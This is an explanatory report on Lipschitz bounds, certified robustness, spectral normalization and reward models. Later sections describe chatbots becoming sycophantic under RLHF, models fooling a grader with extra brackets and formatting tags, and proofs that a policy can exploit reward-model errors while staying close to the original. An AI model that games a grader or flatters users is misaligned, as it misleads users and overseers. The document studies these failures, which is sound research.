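A radius has meaning only when we specify how to measure distance. Consider a 28 × 28 digit image with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. A Euclidean radius of 1.58 covers switching any two pixels from black to white (a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41), but not three (√3 ≈ 1.73). It also covers changing all 784 pixels by up to 0.056 each. If distance is instead the largest change in any one pixel, a radius of 0.3 covers changing every pixel by 0.3 but not changing a single pixel by 0.4.

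The formula also depends on how distance is measured. If both inputs and scores use the largest-coordinate distance, the top score can fall by Lr while the second rises by Lr, so the radius is margin/(2L), or 0.7 in the example. Useful radii can also be harder to obtain with this distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d) on some datasets for simple logical tasks such as AND and OR with d inputs. Other classifiers can reach 1/2 on the same data.

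None of these distances measures meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length is invisible to people. A classifier that ignores every change of that length must therefore still label the pineapple a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues call it an invariance error when the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't.

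Tramèr and colleagues tested a published classifier of handwritten digits that provably keeps the correct label on 87% of the test images even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. A change that large can fade a white stroke to gray and draw a faint new one. They altered 100 images with a program and 50 by hand, always within this limit, and asked 40 people to label samples of the results.

On the 100 automatically altered images, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63%. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct in every case, but the radius was so large that it included images people no longer saw as the original digit.

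Robustness training made invariance errors more common. On automatically altered images that had changed people's answers, an undefended model agreed with people 51% of the time, and one of the robust models 8%. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 per pixel were more prone to these errors than undefended ones, so a smaller radius doesn't remove the problem entirely. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended model.

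Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance, which would solve this problem, is as hard as the original classification task. Under a perfect distance, which they call aligned, every input is closer to all inputs with its own true label than to any input with a different label. One correct example of each label would then be enough to classify everything else, because each new input could take the label of its nearest example. Anyone who had a distance aligned with harm could therefore detect harm perfectly using one harmful example and one harmless one.

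### Edit distance for text

For text, researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing "mix them so that they do not explode" to "mix them so that they do now explode" takes one replacement. Adding "not" to a sentence takes four insertions, counting the space, or one if the distance counts words.

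If a detector should allow the first request and block the second, which differs by one character, it cannot be correct on both and have a certified radius of one edit at either. The certificate would prove that the detector gives both requests the same verdict, so one verdict would be wrong.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) developed the first Lipschitz certificates for the Levenshtein distance. The usual method assumes inputs of fixed length, but an insertion makes a text longer, so they use a distance between vector sequences of different lengths that matches the Levenshtein distance on raw characters. They bound each layer's effect in that distance and multiply the bounds to get G, an upper bound on how much one edit can change the margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, so a margin of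 2.3 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

They trained small classifiers for four tasks and compared the certificates with two other tests. For one edit, they could check every variant of each text, which gives the exact answer. For two edits, there were too many variants to check, so they ran an attack algorithm, which gives an upper limit. Each figure is the percentage of texts that the model classifies correctly and that pass the test.

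| Task | One edit: certified | One edit: exact | Two edits: certified | Two edits: withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 28.7 | 61.0 | 6.8 | 52.2 |
| Fake news (50 texts) | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

On the news topics, the exhaustive check covered up to 85,686 variants of a single text and took 29 seconds on average. The certificate took about a hundredth of a second but failed to verify more than a third of the robust cases.

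Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in a longer text. Certified news items averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. Short commands are likely to be the hardest to certify, because a single word can determine their whole meaning.

These classifiers have one convolutional layer and read individual characters. Current language models are transformers, which first group characters into tokens, and changing one character can change how a whole word is split. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that a certificate for such a model would need Lipschitz bounds for both the tokenizer, which groups the characters, and attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens.

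### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. It computes the weights by taking the dot product of pairs of vectors (multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the products) and applying softmax to the results.

A small example shows why no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs. Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers x, R and −R, and leave out the learned weight matrices. The layer replaces x with the average of x, R and −R, weighted in proportion to e^(x²), e^(xR) and e^(−xR). At x = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to x there is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be any number, the slope has no upper limit.

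*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) traces the problem to a token at zero, which gives all the other tokens the same weight, however far apart they are. A slight change to that token then determines which of the others dominates the average.

If the inputs are bounded, the Lipschitz constant becomes finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because real models have a finite set of possible inputs. But a finite bound can still be too large to use. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the constant for inputs of limited size grows like the square root of the length, so a text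 100 times as long has a constant about ten times as large. In a deep transformer, the product rule multiplies such factors across the layers.

Researchers have tried several repairs:

- *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between two tokens. In the example with R = 10, the distant tokens then get weights of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the slope is about 1. The method has to use the same learned matrix for both tokens in each comparison, since otherwise the layer may again have no finite constant. The bound still worsens as the text gets longer.
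- LipsFormer, which Brau and colleagues describe, replaces every troublesome part of the transformer. One of these is layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard spread and can amplify changes without limit when the original spread is close to zero.
- *LipNeXt* (2026) drops attention altogether. It scales certified image classifiers to billions of parameters using layers whose Lipschitz constants are easier to control.

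Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. So for now, the strongest Lipschitz certificates are for image classifiers, while a chatbot's harm detector is usually a transformer that reads text.

A safeguard's placement relative to attention can determine whether it certifies anything. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) adds random noise inside an image transformer to obtain a certificate. Noise added after an attention block certified nothing, and it didn't affect accuracy at any noise level because the model learned to compensate for it during training. Noise added earlier, just after the model turned image patches into vectors, behaved as the theory predicts.

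Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, without a Lipschitz bound on the model, by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. Brau and colleagues explain that the noise makes the vote shares Lipschitz, on a suitable scale, with a bound that depends only on the noise level. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the top two labels win 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified Euclidean radius is 0.64. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of a sequence instead, and *CERT-ED* (2024) develops such certificates for text classifiers. If each token has a 90% chance of deletion, five edited tokens are all deleted with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the classifier then receives the same text as it would have without the edits. A label that wins 95% of the votes therefore loses at most 41 percentage points after five edits and keeps its majority. The guarantee holds only with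 a stated probability, and Zhang and colleagues note that a single image can require about 100,000 noisy copies.

### When the certifier is wrong

A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Underestimating L is dangerous because the radius formula divides by L, which makes the radius too large. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate.

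The true norm of diag(3, 0.5) is 3, so the one-pass estimate of 2.960 inflates the radius by 1.4%. The same error in each of ten layers inflates it by 14%. If the random starting vector lies almost exactly along the direction that the matrix stretches least, the first few estimates stay near 0.5, and the radius is about six times too large.

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable flaws in the published certifier for GloRo networks. The first is in the power iteration step that rescales a vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length is 10⁻¹⁰, so the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimated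 norm is too small.

To exploit this flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's decisions stayed essentially the same, but the certifier's Lipschitz bound fell sharply. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found a change within that radius that altered the decision. Anyone could publish such a model as robust, and users who checked it with this certifier would get a false confirmation.

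The second flaw was that whenever scores were tied, the program certified the output at every radius, although a tie lies on the boundary between two decisions and has a true radius of zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce ties. The third flaw came from rounding. For weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified every decision at every radius.

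One remedy is Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early can make the radius too small but never too large. Tobler and colleagues built a new certifier around it in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. The certifier uses exact fractions and accounts for its own rounding. Dafny confirmed that it issues a certificate only if no change within the radius can alter the decision.

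The added assurance barely reduced certified accuracy. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, the verified program certified 95.40% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.3, 0.01 percentage points less than the unverified one. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a classifier of small color photographs. After that, each decision took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

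The verified certifier so far handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at almost every step. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about *LipNeXt*, which trains at reduced precision to save computation, so its Lipschitz bound depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

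## What does spectral normalization change in value functions and reward models?

Most people who use spectral normalization want steadier training rather than certificates. In 2021, two research groups applied the method, previously used in image generators, to networks that estimate value.

*Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) explains why the method might transfer from image generation to reinforcement learning. An image generator learns from gradients (directions and rates of improvement) that pass through the discriminator. Many reinforcement learning programs similarly train an actor, the network that chooses actions, through a critic, the network that estimates their value. Training shifts the actor's choices in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so a critic with steep, erratic slopes produces large,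 erratic updates to the actor.

### What the bound limits

A Lipschitz bound L on a value network limits how steeply its estimates can change, but not how far they are from the true values. A bound that is too small forces errors. If two states are a distance d apart and their true values differ by Δ > Ld, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by at least (Δ − Ld)/2.

In the video game Pong, a slightly different paddle position can decide a point when the ball is close. Suppose two such states are 0.1 apart and worth +1 and −1. A network with L = 1 can give them values that differ by at most 0.1, so it misjudges at least one of them by at least 0.95. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) also use Pong, in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to argue that true value functions need not be smooth. When they normalized every layer of a value network, the program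 played worse.

In these experiments, normalizing only one layer worked best, usually the one before the output, which has the most weights. This does not bound the whole network, because the other layers can still grow. If two layers have norms 3 and 2, normalizing the first to 1 lowers the product of the norms from 6 to 2, but further training can raise the second layer's norm to 6 and bring the product back to 6.

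### Better scores on Atari games, and why

Gogianu and colleagues tested spectral normalization on 54 Atari games. They added it to DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action, and to C51, which predicts a probability distribution over that reward. They compared the results with published scores for Rainbow, which adds several improvements to C51. The scores below are percentages of human performance.

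| Program | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN, one layer normalized | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalized | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |

A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean, but spectral normalization lowered the score in only 3 of the 54 games for DQN and 11 for C51.

Smoothness explained little of this improvement. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 programs on simplified versions of the games and recorded the steepest slope of each value network during 100,000 steps of play. Smoother networks played better in Space Invaders but not in Breakout, and some normalized networks played better than ordinary ones despite being steeper. Penalizing steep slopes directly never improved play and usually made it worse.

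They then left the network unnormalized and divided its gradients by the spectral norms before each training step. This doesn't limit the network's slope, but it recovered the gain. It even helped when they used the norms of all the hidden layers, whereas normalizing all those layers stopped the program from learning.

The reason probably lies in Adam, the standard training algorithm. For each weight, Adam divides the average recent gradient m by the gradient's typical size √v plus a small constant ε, and it multiplies the result by the learning rate. Dividing every gradient by the product of the spectral norms, ρ, gives

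(m/ρ) / (√v/ρ + ε) = m / (√v + ρε),

so the only effect is to multiply ε by ρ. Take ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 10. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 then moves at 50% of the learning rate instead of 91%, while one with a gradient of 0.1 still moves at 99%. Since ρ grows during training, weights with small gradients, which are often mostly noise, gradually slow down. Multiplying ε by the norms directly worked about as well as dividing the gradients.

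### Deeper networks, more agents and parallel training

Bjorck and colleagues studied a different problem. Larger networks usually help in image and language tasks, but in reinforcement learning they often made results worse. On five simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each, a larger network did far worse than a small one until the researchers added spectral normalization, after which it matched or beat the small one on all five. On a walking task, for example, the small network scored 477, the larger one 6, and the larger one with normalization 740.

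In a task where the larger network failed, the critic's error rose even on the stored experience it was learning from, so the larger networks were not simply memorizing their data. The gradients also grew and spiked. Bjorck and colleagues argue that normalization helps because a critic with Lipschitz bound L can't pass the actor a gradient larger than L. The Atari experiments don't rule this out, since DQN has no actor. But a proven bound on the critic can't be what steadied the training, because Bjorck and colleagues left the first and last layers unnormalized and their networks contain layer normalization, which can amplify small differences without limit.

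*Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2022) tests the method on teams of agents that rarely receive rewards. In a simulated warehouse, teams with a normalized critic learned somewhat faster but ended with similar scores. In the battle game StarCraft, where the agents received rewards only for deaths, wins and losses, normalization clearly improved results on two of three difficult maps. These results are averages over only four runs.

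The benefit also depends on how a program collects its data. Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU to the Rescue*, found that spectral normalization helped on simulated robots when one copy of the program gathered 2,048 steps of experience before each update, but hurt when 2,048 copies gathered 10 steps each. They also varied the number of copies while holding the total at 2,048 steps. Results with normalization fell as copies were added, while results without it generally improved. Experience from many parallel copies is less repetitive, so training may need less damping there, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

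### When a slope limit brings values closer to the truth

A Lipschitz bound can help limit the error in a value estimate when a program learns from simulated experience. The program first learns a model that predicts the next state, then trains its value network on the predictions. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) proves an error bound for this setting, and a simplified version has a short derivation.

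Let e be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the actual one. Using the predicted state changes its estimated value by at most Le, so each update is off by at most γLe, where γ is the discount factor. Let δ be the largest error the network makes in fitting its training targets. These errors accumulate in the same way as a reward error does in value iteration, so the final error D satisfies

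D ≤ (γLe + δ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, L = 10, e = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the estimated values are within 1.4 of the true ones. This bound requires the correct reward function, an accurate model of the environment and a network that fits its targets well.

Lowering L reduces the first term but tends to raise δ, because a smoother network can represent fewer functions. In a test on balancing a pendulum, the fitting error fell sharply as the limit on L rose from 100 to 1,000. The error due to the model kept growing as the limit rose, and the program performed best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000. The usual limit in spectral normalization, 1, would have been far too strict.

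Spectral normalization also restricts the network everywhere, although the derivation requires smoothness only around the predicted states. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* compares it with a local method that penalizes the largest change in value within a small distance of the states in the training data. On three complex simulated robots, spectral normalization barely improved on an unregularized network, while the local method did better. On the humanoid robot, the local method took about 60% of the steps to reach the final performance of a standard method that uses seven environment models.

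### What later work confirms

Results from 2025 and 2026 support the view that value networks need some form of normalization, but spectral normalization is no longer the obvious choice. In *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025), it noticeably improved networks with one family of adjustable activation functions. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) compares it with a newer method on five humanoid tasks, and the newer method learned faster and scored higher. Researchers also apply spectral normalization to actors, as in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025).

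*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that layer normalization is the most important design choice for critics of ordinary size. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares layer normalization with a method that keeps vectors at a fixed length. Both worked well, with little difference between them, while a critic with neither failed almost completely at inserting a peg. Layer normalization provides no finite Lipschitz constant, so its gains can't depend on a guaranteed limit on the critic's slope.

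The optimization explanation has held up better. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) relies on a related effect. In a network with batch normalization, which standardizes activity across a group of examples, growing weights shrink the gradients without changing the output. Fixing the size of the weights prevents this. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives both explanations for spectral normalization, the smoother value function and the rescaled gradients, but it applies the method without testing which explanation is right.

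### A smooth reward model that favors flattery

Little published work applies spectral normalization, or any other method that guarantees a Lipschitz bound, to the reward models used to train chatbots. A small example shows what such a bound would and would not achieve.

Suppose a reward model describes each answer by two numbers, its accuracy and its agreement with the user, and computes the score as 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × agreement. The weights (0.8, 0.6) form a vector of length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and spectral normalization changes nothing. An honest answer at (0.5, 0) scores 0.40, and a flattering one at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.70. The answers are about 0.95 apart, so the bound allows their scores to differ by up to 0.95, well above the actual gap of 0.30.

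Training a chatbot on such scores usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this training, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. If β = 10 and flattering answers score 0.3 higher than the others, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so a chatbot that flattered 10% of the time would do so 69% of the time.

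For two answers a distance d apart, a reward model with Lipschitz bound L can change the odds between them by at most a factor of e^(βLd). Lowering L therefore weakens the push toward flattery, but it weakens the push toward better answers just as much. If developers divide every score by 10 and multiply β by 10, the trained chatbot is the same. Dividing the scores also makes no difference if the system generates 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 10% chance of being flattering and the reward model scores flattery highest, the system returns a flattering answer 81% of the time.

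Real reward models learn this preference from people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Shapira and colleagues report that reward models often give higher rewards to answers that agree with the user, and that this difference in reward changed the chatbot's behavior in every configuration they tested.

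### Fewer sharp peaks to exploit

A slope limit is more useful against narrow errors. Suppose all honest answers score 0.5, while 99% of flattering answers score 0.2 and the other 1% score 2.0 because of some odd formatting. Flattering answers average only 0.22, but at β = 10 the few high scores dominate, and training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 33,000. If each high-scoring answer lies within 0.1 of an ordinary flattering one, a slope limit of L = 1 caps its score at 0.3. With the other scores unchanged, training then cuts the odds of flattery to about a twentieth of their original value.

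The best evidence that such peaks matter comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They reason that if the true reward has Lipschitz constant L, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of any two nearby answers whose scores differ by more than L times the distance between them. They penalize large gradients in the chatbot's own training, which steers it away from sharp peaks, but they don't limit the reward model's slope.

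In one experiment, a small language model learned to solve math problems while a second model graded its answers. It solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, but only 1.9% after training without a penalty. In such runs, models learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and formatting tags. The model solved 55.5% when trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty may favor "flat but incorrect maxima", although they did not observe this. A broad preference for flattery could be an error of that kind.

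Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, came closer to smoothing the reward model itself. They trained it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the training loss. This encourages smoothness with respect to meaning, but without a proven bound on how much the score can change. They then measured how often the model preferred the better of two answers, both on the original texts and after changes such as typos, paraphrases and different formatting.

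| Type of question | Standard model: original, altered | Paraphrase-trained model: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy when the text changed, and chatbots tuned with it won up to 59% of comparisons against those tuned with the standard model. On safety questions, its judgments were more stable but less accurate on both the original and the altered texts. This may be because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

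Consistency and accuracy can also improve together. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that judge robot behavior from images and a written instruction. Penalizing differences between the scores for paraphrases of the same instruction made the scores more consistent and more accurate. Each training example also came with a correct measure of the robot's progress.

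*HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with ones that exploit the reward model, finds the internal directions that distinguish them, and removes only those directions from the final scoring weights. In the flattery example, removing the weight on agreement puts the honest answer ahead, 0.40 to 0.16, whereas a uniform slope limit would have left the flattering answer ahead.

Closeness to the true reward supports a conclusion about the trained chatbot, while a slope limit does not. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the learned reward is close to the true one on average over the original model's answers, gains on the learned reward carry over to the true one. It uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models helps. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, but it would not remove a preference for flattery that they all learned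 from the same raters.

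## When does a bound on internal states become a bound on harm?

A learning system's internal state determines a score, the score determines which output the system chooses, the output leads to an action, and the action may harm people. Lipschitz bounds, spectral normalization and contraction limit what happens inside the network, usually up to the score. A bound on harm also needs a limit on each of the later steps.

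### A limit at every link

Suppose a network inside an insulin pump computes a score from its internal state, and the pump sets the dose from the score. If a disturbance moves the internal state by at most 0.1, three limits carry that number through to the patient:

1. The score changes by at most 2 per unit of internal state, so it moves by at most 0.2.
2. The dose changes by at most 1 unit of insulin per unit of score, so it moves by at most 0.2 units.
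3. Blood sugar changes by at most 50 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter) per unit of insulin, so it moves by at most 10 mg/dL.

This is a guarantee about a patient, but only the first limit comes from the network. The second comes from the pump's design and the third from medical evidence. In someone four times as sensitive to insulin, the same disturbance could lower blood sugar by 40 mg/dL.

The argument also needs a known starting point, because the chain limits only the change. A drop from 100 to 90 mg/dL is harmless, while a drop from 55 to 45 can be dangerous. In general, if the undisturbed system causes harm H₀ and the links have Lipschitz bounds L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, a disturbance of size r leads to harm of at most

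H₀ + (L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ) · r.

If even one of these bounds is unknown or infinite, the formula gives no limit, however small the others are.

A chatbot's output depends on settings as well as weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of Qwen3 models with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off and on. The unsafe rate, which is the share of final answers that an AI judge marked as harmful, was higher with thinking on at all four model sizes. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with 8 billion, a difference too small to be statistically clear. The weights were identical in both modes, so no limit on weight changes could have prevented the increase. The measured harm also depends on which part of the output is judged, since a model can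 give harmful help in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

### Bounded regions that contain harmful states

A system can cause harm even when its internal state stays within strict limits. In many language models, layer normalization keeps the rescaled token vectors in a bounded region. That region includes the vectors that occur when the model writes a recipe and when it writes instructions for making a nerve agent. Similarly, a pump that never gives more than 10 units of insulin can still kill a child for whom 8 units is a fatal dose.

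Shrinking the region that contains a system's internal states reduces harm only if it removes harmful states. Even forward invariance, which guarantees that a state starting inside a set never leaves it, protects people only if the set contains no harmful states.

### Thresholds between score and action

Suppose an insurer's system pays a $1 million claim if the claim's score is above zero and otherwise pays nothing. A change in the score from −0.01 to 0.01 then changes the payment by $1 million, as would any smaller change from below zero to above it, so the payment as a function of the score has no Lipschitz constant. A smaller Lipschitz bound on the network that computes the score means that a given disturbance can reverse fewer decisions, but each reversal still changes the payment by $1 million.

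The insurer can restore this link by adding a margin to the payment threshold. If disturbances move the score by at most 0.02, the system can pay automatically only when the score is above 0.02 and send claims that score between 0 and 0.02 to a person. The system will then never automatically pay a claim whose undisturbed score is 0 or less.

Random sampling can also make expected harm change smoothly with a network's internal states. Language models usually pick each token at random, with probabilities that change gradually as the scores change. If a disturbance moves at most 0.1% of the probability from some outputs to others, and no output can do more than $1 million of damage, the expected damage rises by at most $1,000. A single output could still do the full $1 million of damage, and that cap has to come from outside the network, for example from a payment limit at the bank.

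### Many small steps

A limit on the harm from each step does not by itself limit the total harm, which can grow with the number of steps. An agent that can lose at most 10 cents per transaction can lose $100,000 in a million transactions. Likewise, if each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps is 63%.

Errors can also compound. Let each step multiply the existing error by a gain g and add a new error of 0.01, starting from zero. The error then grows as follows:

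| Gain per step | Error after 100 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.02 | 3.1 | about 10,000 |

With a gain of 0.98, the process is contracting and the error never exceeds 0.5. But if each step does harm in proportion to the current error, the harm accumulates, and over 500 steps the errors add up to about 225. Contraction limits the harm at any one time, but limiting the total also requires that the system run for a limited time or that the harm fade to zero.

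Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found such a case in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. They trained a program to give insulin using a proxy reward that put weight on the cost of the drug, while the true reward measured the patient's health. One resulting program chose nearly the same doses as a trusted program but tended to give slightly less. These small differences accumulated, and its patients' typical blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

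They then compared two ways of keeping the new program close to the trusted one. Limiting how far its actions could differ from the trusted program's gave a true reward of −73.4 at best (in thousands, where higher is better), slightly worse than the trusted program's −72.6. Limiting the difference in how often it reached each combination of state and action gave −47.6. Training on the proxy with neither limit gave −599, and training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. The more successful limit applied to the patient's condition, which the dose affects, as well as to the dose itself.

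### Distances that do not track harm

No standard distance measures harm, just as none measures meaning. An assistant that manages databases might represent each command by two numbers. The first describes the tone of the request and runs from −10 to 10. The second is 0 if the command applies to a test copy and 0.1 if it applies to live customer data.

A very polite and a very rude request to delete the test copy are then 20 units apart but do the same harm. Requests in the same tone to delete the test copy and the live data are only 0.1 apart, and the second might cost $5 million. The slope of the harm therefore reaches at least $50 million per unit of distance, so a disturbance that looks negligible in the network can be disastrous. Because distance doesn't track harm, the outputs can also become unsafe while the safety representation stays intact.

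Developers can give the second number more weight in the distance, as contraction metrics allow. But to choose the weights, they must already know which directions lead to harm. Tramèr and colleagues' result on perfect distances suggests that this knowledge is about as hard to get as a perfect harm detector.

### Staying close to a trusted model

Instead of limiting internal states, developers can limit how much a model's outputs change. The usual penalty for moving a chatbot away from its original model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

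D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, P(x) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if training changes nothing. Developers hope that a chatbot close to the original cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope can fail completely. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The proxy reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than e⁻ᵃᵗ for every a > 0. In that case, a chatbot can have an average proxy reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the original is as small as one likes.

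The proof increases the probability of a reward above an extremely high threshold t to 10/t, which raises the average reward by at least about 10. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding t was 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it was e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
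| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As the threshold rises, the divergence needed for the same gain stays near 10 with the light tail but keeps shrinking with the heavy tail. If the true value is light-tailed, a chatbot that diverges this little from the original has almost the same average true value. It therefore gets a large proxy reward but is no better than before.

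The theorem shows that such chatbots exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that training against a fixed penalty may instead raise both the reward and the divergence, and the true value might then rise too. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit.

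It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe an error that averages zero at every level of true value but varies only among mediocre answers. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for them stops improving the true value.

The heavy-tail condition does not seem to hold for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot looked approximately normal, and a normal distribution is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that a reward model scores unusually highly. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. However, other experiments have found that heavy training against a reward model eventually lowers true quality,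 and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice.

A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post with the same results, objected that for a chatbot to learn such behavior, some of the extremely high rewards would probably have to occur during training, where developers could easily notice them as outliers. The post had said the problem was impossible to detect from the chatbot's actions alone. In response, its writers changed "impossible" to "difficult", but they remained concerned about future training methods that people cannot inspect in this way.

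Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second, so the penalty rises rather than falls as the exploited answers become rarer. They prove that bounding this divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed rewards, but their theorem does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t³.

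An experiment tested this by training a small chatbot on proxy scores raised to powers of up to 10, which made the scores heavy-tailed without changing their order. With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalty, the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off. The stronger model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a limit on proxy gains does not imply that true value improves.

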